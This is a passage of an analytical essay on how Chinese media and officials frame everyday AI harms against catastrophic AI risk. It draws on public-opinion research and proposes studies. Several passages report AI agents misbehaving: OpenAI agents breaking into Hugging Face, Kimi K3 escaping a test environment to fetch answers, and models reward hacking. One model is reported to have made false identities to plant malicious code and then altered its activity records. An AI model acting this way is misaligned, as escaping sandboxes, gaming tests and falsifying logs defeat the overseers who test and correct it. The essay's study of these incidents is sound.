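Here *M* is the amount of recent news about the issue, and *Q* is the share of the public that was concerned about a rival issue. *N* is the amount of news about the rival, and *P* is the share already concerned about the issue itself. The numbers *b* and *c* measure how strongly the two kinds of coverage shift public concern. With several rivals, the model adds up their effects.

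Zhu applied this to the US budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using 16 national polls and news from three television networks and *The New York Times*. News of the deficit drew public concern away from the war around the government shutdown of October 1990, and news of the war drew it away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. But news about either issue made people more concerned about the recession. Zhu's explanation is that reporters often speculated about how the war or the deficit would harm the economy.

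Zhu counts four of the six relationships as competition, but two of those four were not statistically significant. The polls also asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, so someone who switches from "the deficit" to "the war" may be just as worried about the deficit as before. The study is therefore better evidence that issues compete to be named most important than that concern about one issue reduces concern about another.

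### Is there a finite pool of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Early support for this hypothesis came from the 2008 recession, when concern about climate change fell and doubts about whether it was real or serious increased.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a more direct test because it suddenly gave nearly everyone a new worry. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues tracked attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

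*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, an earlier poster on the project by Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses from December 2019 to August 2020 in six cities, including Beijing and Shanghai, and another 5,000 from a representative American sample. The team also collected 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When COVID-19 received more news coverage, climate change and terrorism received less, while the economy and unemployment received more. As with the recession Zhu studied, a new threat seems to draw attention away from unrelated subjects and towards related ones. Whether AI fraud competes with AI catastrophe for attention may therefore depend on whether editors and readers think of them as the same subject.

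*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, the team's preprint, reports in its supplementary tables that among 3,806 Chinese respondents, those who worried more about COVID-19 were more supportive of climate policies. The link was weaker than in Italy or the United States, and it doesn't prove causation, since some people worry about everything. But the poster also reports that when a person became more worried about COVID-19, their worry about climate change tended to rise too, which differences in temperament between people can't explain.

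British evidence is similar. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*. Three of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly, and the fourth fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%, so tweet counts alone might have been a misleading measure of public concern.

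Other studies have found that worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic or armed conflicts. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence for the hypothesis mixed. Climate change may also be a poor guide to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry after years of news and argument. Few people have worried about superintelligence for that long, so other news might displace that worry more easily.

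Western polls allow a rough check on whether concern about everyday harm reduces concern about catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure was holding steady. Some polls also found growing concern about job loss and deepfakes. If these growing concerns were reducing concern about loss of control, the 60% figure should have fallen. But the polls used different questions and samples, and concern about loss of control might have risen if people had been less worried about job loss and deepfakes.

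### What headlines about extinction do to everyday worries

Western critics have argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, which is the opposite of the complaint about Chinese media. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports the best-known experiments on competition between AI risks. The three online experiments involved 10,800 people in 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

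Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

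As expected, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected opinions about immediate risks. The adjusted p-value accounts for how many hypotheses the researchers tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as statistically significant if the value is below 0.05.

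| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
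| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven estimates is negative, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It is the largest of the seven in size and narrowly misses significance, so that experiment alone would have left real doubt. But the third experiment was larger and did not reproduce the fall. A rough calculation from its published p-value gives a 95% range of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, which excludes a fall that large.

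These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI, but they do not show that stories about fraud never reduce fear of catastrophe. Participants rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, probably in part because many people have seen a deepfake or know someone whose job is at risk. Fear of extinction rests on less experience, so it might be easier to reduce, but people who think extinction is unlikely also have less fear to lose. The participants were American or British and answered after reading five headlines, whereas Chinese readers have seen fraud warnings for years.

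Hoes and Gilardi's data could help answer the opposite question, whether reading about immediate risks makes people less worried about existential ones, because the group that read about immediate risks rated both kinds. The article plots every group's average ratings, but its main text gives no estimate of this effect. The data are public, so another researcher could calculate it without a new experiment. The result would not cover China, and no experiment published in English seems to have tested the effect on Chinese readers.

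*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result on individual worry leaves open whether one set of risks takes funding, expertise or regulators' attention from another. A ministry has a limited budget and staff, and officials could assign most of its AI specialists to fraud even if every citizen worried equally about both dangers.

### How wording changes the fear of AI

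In seven experiments on a narrower question about AI and fear, the Chinese psychologists Wu and colleagues compared two ways of presenting a forecast of "AI unemployment". In their example, one version says AI will replace 77% of human jobs, including those in services, manufacturing and agriculture. The other adds figures for those sectors of 24%, 26% and 27% respectively.

The forecasts are equally bad, but people who saw the separate figures felt less threatened by AI. Wu and colleagues think readers treat each sector in a plain list as further evidence of the threat, but average separate percentages and get a number much smaller than 77%. People felt less threatened even when the version with separate figures predicted greater job losses. The effect appeared mainly among people comfortable with ambiguity, and it also made participants more supportive of AI research.

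A Chinese editor can therefore make the same forecast more or less frightening by choosing how to present the numbers. But the experiments varied the wording of one risk and did not test whether fear of unemployment reduces fear of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work mainly for advocacy groups, found in a test with 1,063 respondents that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk the least. This does not show that messages about jobs and children make those about existential risk less persuasive.

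### A study that could detect crowding out

A convincing study would need to measure news coverage and worry separately. For the news, researchers could collect everything that the same official, commercial and self-media outlets publish over several years, including articles that don't mention AI. They could label the risks in the AI articles with the method that Allaham and colleagues used for English articles, and have Chinese-speaking coders check the language model's labels. They would count reprints separately and give incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in their own category.

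The main measure should be the number of catastrophe stories, not their share. The researchers would also need to know how much news about catastrophe was available. They could count the relevant reports from foreign news agencies each week and check how many of them Chinese outlets picked up.

Next they would compare ordinary months with months of anti-fraud publicity, such as the campaign of June 2026. They would need more than one campaign, because Xi's speech and OpenAI's admission came only weeks after the June one and would probably have increased stories about loss of control whether or not fraud coverage had been displacing them.

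The most useful comparison would be between outlets' front pages or bulletins, which have fixed space, and their websites, which don't. Suppose foreign agencies carry 50 reports about catastrophic AI risk in an ordinary month, and the Chinese outlets feature 20 of them on front pages and 30 online. In a month with an anti-fraud campaign and another 50 reports, the front pages feature 12 and the websites still carry 30. If this pattern recurred with each campaign and the front-page number rose again afterwards, fraud coverage would probably be crowding out coverage of catastrophic risk. If both numbers fell, the cause might be a directive to avoid the subject. If both stayed the same, fraud coverage would not be taking news space from catastrophic risk.

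Testing whether reading about everyday AI harm reduces worry about catastrophe would require an experiment. *How risk communication affects public trust in government* randomly assigned people in China to read different accounts of genetically modified food, then asked how worried they were and whether the government should promote or ban it. A similar experiment on AI could send Chinese adults a few articles a week for a month. One group would read about AI fraud, another about AI and job loss, a third about fraud without AI, and a fourth about harmless uses of AI. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether any change came from reading about AI or merely from reading about crime.

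Participants should rate each danger on its own scale, because in a ranking one worry can rise only if another falls. The researchers could measure attention separately by offering a list of headlines and recording who opens a story about losing control of AI. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small change in worry, a tenth of a standard deviation.

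A statistically insignificant result would not refute crowding out, because a small or badly run experiment could easily miss a real effect. The researchers should decide in advance what fall in worry would be too small to matter, perhaps that same tenth of a standard deviation. The claim that fraud stories noticeably reduce Chinese readers' worry about catastrophe would fail the test if the 95% range for the articles' effect excluded any fall larger than that, both at the end of the month and some weeks later.

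## Could concern about everyday harm come to include catastrophic risk?

Experiments with American and British readers suggest that worrying about one AI danger doesn't necessarily reduce worry about another. One worry might also lead to the other. Someone whose AI assistant has emptied their bank account might find it easier to believe that a stronger system could escape everyone's control.

*Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (1986), by the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues, describes two ways of connecting concerns, based on research into peace activists, neighbourhood groups and religious movements. In frame bridging, someone links two compatible but unconnected concerns, as a columnist would by arguing that face-swap fraud and runaway AI both come from companies releasing products too early. In frame extension, a group widens its original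 concern to include another, usually one that matters to people it hopes to recruit. For example, a consumer association that started with apps that charge people without asking might go on to campaign about AI systems that nobody can switch off.

Snow and colleagues wrote about movements that recruit members, and the Chinese state rarely allows such movements to operate independently. In China, regulators, editors, scholars and engineers are best placed to connect everyday harm with catastrophic risk. They should find this easier if the two dangers share a cause and a remedy, and if the audience trusts whoever makes the connection.

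### Why fraud is a poor starting point

Fraud has credible speakers, since the police appear in nearly every story about it, but it doesn't meet the other two conditions. Face-swap fraud needs a criminal and stops when the police catch him, whereas loss of control can happen without one. The remedies also differ. Regulators require companies to label AI-generated content, which may help viewers recognise a fake face but does nothing to keep an AI system within its permissions.

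Concern about fraud could extend more easily to deliberate mass harm, because both involve people misusing AI. Version 2.0 of China's AI safety framework warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as Sheehan and Singer report. It also said that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Readers who have learned from the police that criminals misuse AI need only imagine a larger crime to follow this argument. One proposed remedy, keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of training data, also resembles content control, which Chinese regulators have long practised.

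The framework calls this danger "loss of control" over knowledge of such weapons. The phrase here refers to people losing control of information, and the AI may do exactly what its user asks. A reader could therefore fully accept this warning without considering an AI that acts against everyone's wishes.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

AI agents could connect everyday harm to catastrophic risk more directly, because an agent can do harm that its user never wanted. In May 2026, the CAC and other government bodies issued guidelines on agents, titled "Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of AI Agents" in David Cowhig's translation. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the guidelines list "operational loss of control" (运行失控) as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. They require developers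 to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also state that users should have the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

In this list, loss of control is a product fault that engineers can test for and customers can complain about. But it has the same cause as in some of the more serious scenarios, where a system pursues its task by means that nobody approved. Some remedies would also apply to those scenarios, such as limits on what the system can access and a way to stop it. So the guidelines give Chinese writers an official term that they could apply to a shopping assistant and, later, to a much more dangerous system.

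The rule that users have the final say would be harder to extend to catastrophic risk. An owner who has to approve every payment and file deletion would probably read five requests a day, but at two hundred he would probably click "yes" without looking. A system much more intelligent than its owner could also make a harmful plan look sensible. The rule depends on people understanding the agent, and many warnings about superintelligence concern systems that people can't understand.

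The most thorough attempt to widen the subject came from Hu Naying 呼娜英, who works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Hu's article *AI越界警示* (2026), published in a Xinhua newspaper on 28 October, describes AI risk as spreading from harmful content to *xingwei yuejie* (行为越界, "behaviour that crosses the line"). In its examples, some models took shortcuts to get test answers. Others concluded that a target was probably real, then reasoned that it was part of the test and continued. One model created false identities to slip malicious code into a real software project, then altered its activity records when people questioned it.

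Hu then warns that as companies connect agents to financial trading, industrial software and energy systems, a mistake in one task could spread to related businesses. Several agents that share tools and information could make the damage worse. Once agents control robots and machinery, they could injure people. Hu does not go as far as human extinction, and says the incidents do not prove that AI in general is out of control or conscious. But a reader who starts out concerned about a chatbot's bad answer and accepts each step could come to worry about physical danger from machines, even when no criminal is involved.

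Hu's remedies fit both small and large accidents. Hu argues that telling a model to stay offline or respect its permissions is no substitute for cutting off its network access and restricting those permissions. Agents that handle money, important data or production equipment should need human confirmation. Independent testers should examine highly autonomous models before release, and developers should test them again after major updates. Hu admits that Chinese methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities need more work.

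Popular journalism makes the same connection more quickly. A week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Science and Technology Daily ran a video explainer by Chen Jie 陈杰 (2026), *OpenAI智能体侵入Hugging Face，AI真的会“造反”吗？*. Chen asked experts how an AI could break into a network by itself, whether it might one day become conscious and "rebel", and what people should watch for in daily use. The answers to the last question give viewers the practical advice that warnings about superintelligence usually lack. On 5 August, the state portal China.com.cn 中国网 published similar guidance under a headline warning readers about AI "acting on its own" (自作主张).

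A story about an agent that deleted its owner's family photographs or spent the rent money would serve this purpose even better. It would have a victim and perhaps a company to blame, readers could imagine it happening to them, and reporters would not have to explain technical concepts such as sandboxes. But it might not make anyone more worried about catastrophe, because readers might only conclude that they should take practical precautions, such as backing up their photographs.

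### A break-in abroad and an escape at home

The Hugging Face break-in was an accident with no human culprit on the scene, and some Chinese writers immediately connected it to the end of humanity. In a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, Zhong first compares the models to an exam candidate who runs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Within two paragraphs, Zhong brings up *The Terminator* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips, and which keeps using up land and energy until it has covered a dead planet with them.

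This is a clear example of frame bridging. Zhong identifies a common cause: a capable system with a single goal and enough tools could combine hundreds of small, harmless-looking operations into a course of action its designers never imagined. The remedies are those Chinese regulators already recommend for commercial agents, such as clear limits on what the agents may decide and records of what they did. Zhong also quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

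Other outlets treated the break-in more as a foreign disaster. China.com 中华网 ran *美国发生AI失控事故 OpenAI自家AI入侵Hugging Face* (2026) in its military section. The headline, which begins "AI loss-of-control accident occurs in the United States", presents loss of control as a real event but gives Chinese readers little reason to wonder about the AI agents on their own phones.

When Kimi K3 escaped its test in August, the first English reports stressed the model's Chinese origin and the danger. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) described the event as an escape from a British government test environment, although a private company had run the test. The next day, the Chinese technology site QbitAI published Heng Yu's joking account of a star pupil's escape.

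Heng's article acknowledges the wider problem, placing Kimi K3 after models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a summer of frequent "loss of control". It also mentions a social media user who wondered whether AI companies were using such escapes to advertise their models' capabilities.

National Business Daily also reported that the Chinese developer, Moonshot, had seen its agents misbehave before the August test. In a technical report published on 27 July, Moonshot's Kimi team wrote that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The team also wrote that unexpected actions by its agents had repeatedly crashed the systems they ran on in early experiments.

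The newspaper supported its point that Chinese models are weaker at cyberattacks with results from a joint British and American evaluation. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American model. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small and poorly defended simulated networks by itself once inside them. Wang Tiezhen 王铁震, formerly Hugging Face's head of ecosystem for the Asia-Pacific region, told the newspaper that independent auditors should be in place before models become better at attacking.

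The coverage of Kimi K3 was certainly lighter in tone, but that may not be because the model was Chinese. Kimi had done much less harm, and Zhong's article about OpenAI includes a similar joke about exams. The clearest difference is that Zhong blames the break-in partly on American policy, while neither Heng's article nor the National Business Daily report discusses whether Chinese policy contributed to Kimi's escape. Even this comparison is somewhat unfair, because Zhong was writing political commentary for a party website and the other two articles are news reports for commercial outlets.

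A fairer comparison would use the same outlets' reports on Kimi K3 and on an American model that also got online through a badly configured test and did no damage. If the American case still produced more talk of *The Terminator*, nationality would be a likely reason. Hu's October article avoids the issue by not naming the misbehaving models' companies or countries. It mentions models that fetched test answers from outside, as Kimi K3 did, and distinguishes this from breaking into working systems.

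### The minister of state security and the hackers

Cybersecurity connects everyday harm with catastrophe differently. Ordinary people already know about stolen passwords, and the same skills could let an attacker shut down a power grid. On 13 September 2026, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin made a version of this argument in the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace*. The finance site JRJ 金融界 reprinted the six risks he listed, in this order:

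1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours.
2. AI makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more automatic.
3. Foreign spies collect data with AI, and careless Chinese users leak it.
4. Some countries monopolise advanced technology and cut others off from it.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and outdated laws disrupt social governance.
6. AI changes how countries fight wars.

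The six do not include AI that escapes human control. The closest risk comes under spying and leaks, where the minister mentions "lobster" agents, a nickname for OpenClaw, the tool that people queued to install in early 2026. He warns that outsiders could take over an agent's control of a device and that the agent could leak users' private information, so in both cases the danger comes from other people.

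The second risk comes closest to connecting concern about everyday harm with concern about catastrophic risk. The minister said cybersecurity was entering a stage of fully automated attack and defence, with AI fighting AI, and named two American models as signs of the change, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. A model that can find a weakness, plan an attack and carry it out for a hacker could do the same with no hacker involved, and OpenAI's models had done so two months before. A writer could therefore easily extend the minister's warning to loss of control.

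The minister's recommendations would also help against both dangers. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, and laws covering research and development as well as use. The platform, for example, could detect a runaway agent as well as a foreign intruder.

Other parts of his plan could protect against foreign attack but increase the danger from systems nobody controls. The minister asked for more research on chips and software, and a government that fears foreign hackers has good reason to build stronger AI as quickly as it can. That same speed could make uncontrolled systems more likely. He also criticised closed-source technology, but according to Reuters, experts worry about open models because anyone can modify and redistribute them with little oversight. The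 opening section, in Cowhig's translation, calls innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

A minister of state security is a powerful advocate, but he may also narrow the discussion, partly because intelligence agencies keep much of what they know secret. The first risk he names is hostile people who spread rumours and stir up confrontation, so a blogger who warned that a Chinese laboratory was being reckless could be seen as one of them. Martin notes that the minister left out China's own offensive cyber operations. The minister might persuade officials to spend money on AI security while giving the public no role beyond watching for spies and avoiding foreign apps.

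*以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线*, a *People's Daily* essay of 4 November 2026, opens with Xi's questions about thinking machines and about safety when algorithms make decisions. The task in its headline is to build a "people's line of defence" in cybersecurity. This turns a philosophical question into a job for the whole population, but the job is to guard networks, not to debate how far AI development should go.

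Views within the state differ. The day after the minister's article, a standards body under the CAC published version 3.0 of the safety framework, which features loss of control prominently. Two weeks earlier, a CAC official, Wang Lihong 王丽宏, had told reporters about five AI security risks. The portal Sina tagged Jiemian 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), a report on her remarks, with keywords that include agents, permissions, boundaries and loss of control. Tags are only a rough guide to an article, but these are closer to Hu's concerns than to the minister's.

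### From lost jobs to the question of control

Fear of losing work could lead people to ask more broadly who decides what AI is for. ChinaTalk suggests that ordinary people in both China and the United States are starting to connect the technology with the powerful interests behind it. One joke that spread online was colleague.skill, a program that promises to "distill" your co-workers so that the company can keep using their knowledge after AI has replaced them.

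Some Chinese proposals deal with ownership directly. Researchers in China were debating a "robot tax" by 2019. Wang Xingxing 王兴兴, founder of the robot maker Unitree, revived the idea by suggesting that a company might send robots to farm wasteland and give the state a share of the harvest. Cai Lei 蔡磊, a former vice-president of the online retailer JD.com, objected that such a tax would take resources from leading companies when China needed to compete internationally. Selena Guo, a researcher at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that ideas like these have not necessarily reached the wider public.

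Arguments about ownership don't directly address catastrophic risk. AI systems could escape human control even if a robot tax paid every displaced worker a comfortable pension, and millions of people could lose their jobs to perfectly obedient AI. One argument that could connect the two concerns is that workers have influence partly because companies and governments need them. If AI did nearly all useful work, people could no longer strike, and a government could collect its revenue without them. They would then have little power to correct a system that was going wrong, even if the AI still did what it was told.

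Version 2.0 of the safety framework contains the beginning of that argument, since it predicts that labour will lose value in production. But it treats this as a social problem, separate from the loss of human control. Connecting the two would raise an awkward question about who should control AI. Sheehan and Singer describe one of the party's fears as AI escaping human control, "and therefore the party's". If that is right, officials have strong reason to prevent loss of control, but much less reason to invite workers to discuss who should have it.

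It is also unclear who could make the argument credibly. The official trade union has to support the adoption of AI. Economists can discuss inequality, but their usual remedies are better pensions and fairer pay, which do not restrain a dangerous system. Judges who rule on dismissals, as in the model court cases, decide whether an employer broke the law, not how powerful its software should become. Job loss has the largest audience of the three routes, but it is probably the least connected to catastrophe.

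### What moved policy on AI companions

Something that official media once praised can become a recognised danger, as AI companions did. According to ChinaTalk, state media presented digital people as a sign of modernisation and a possible answer to the shortage of elderly care. Companies rushed to create virtual news anchors, teachers, livestream hosts and companions.

Attention turned to protecting children after the Shanghai authorities acted over sexual content on Dream Island (筑梦岛), an AI companion platform. Courts meanwhile heard cases about AI pornography and about AI characters that violated real people's rights. In 2026, regulators issued provisional measures on human-like interactive AI services, limiting how minors can use AI companions.

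ChinaTalk's account suggests why this case moved so quickly. The victims were minors, whom nearly everyone wants to protect. A named company had produced the material, and officials already policed sexual content, so they didn't need a new theory of AI to object to it. Court rulings then helped define what was acceptable, and regulators turned those limits into general rules. The order of events fits the idea that a visible victim mattered, but doesn't prove it. Version 2.0 of the framework had already named emotional dependence on AI as a risk, so regulators might have written rules about AI companions even without Dream Island.

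The agent guidelines are evidence that officials sometimes act before anyone is harmed. They listed operational loss of control in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. But guidance for developers requires only a group of experts who can foresee a problem. Turning a whole industry's news coverage from praise to warning, or persuading officials to limit a popular product, probably takes more than foresight and may require actual harm, such as an injured child or stolen savings.

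This is a serious difficulty for catastrophic risk, because extinction would leave no victims to complain. Smaller accidents would have to stand in for it. The Hugging Face break-in could do this only partly, since its victim was an American company, and the Kimi K3 escape had no obvious victim. A Chinese AI agent that shut down a hospital's computers would be much closer to the Dream Island case.

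Even then, the response might address only the kind of accident that prompted it. The measures on companions restrict how minors use human-like AI but don't stop companies from making it more persuasive. After a hospital accident, regulators might require human supervision of every medical agent but do nothing about the development of more capable models. For concern to extend further, someone with authority would have to argue publicly that the accident was a warning about the next generation of AI. Zeng Yi might do so, as the *People's Daily* has printed similar arguments from him.

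### A word that can make danger sound ordinary

The word *shikong* ("loss of control") helps to connect small accidents with large ones because it covers both, but that breadth could also make the large ones seem less frightening. When the headline is that Kimi K3 has "lost control too" and the article is about the model copying some answers, readers learn that loss of control can be mildly funny. If they see the word every week in stories about agents that send the wrong email, they could take a warning that humanity may lose control of AI to be about similarly minor mistakes.

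Chinese specialists are already trying to prevent this confusion. Hu uses "crossing the line" (*yuejie*) for what the models did and reserves *shikong* for a general loss of control, which has not happened. This distinction is more accurate and helps prevent overuse of the stronger term. But it also loses some of the advantage of a shared term, because a reader who sees only *yuejie* in stories about agents may never connect them with a general loss of control.

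A fairly inexpensive experiment could test which effect is stronger. Researchers could give Chinese readers the same report about an agent that spent its owner's money, calling the incident a malfunction in one version, *yuejie* in another and *shikong* in a third. They could then ask the readers how likely it is that humans will permanently lose control of AI. If the *shikong* version raised that estimate, the official vocabulary of 2026 might be preparing the public to take catastrophic risk seriously. If it lowered the estimate, or made readers less interested in a later article about superintelligence, the word would be making the danger sound ordinary.
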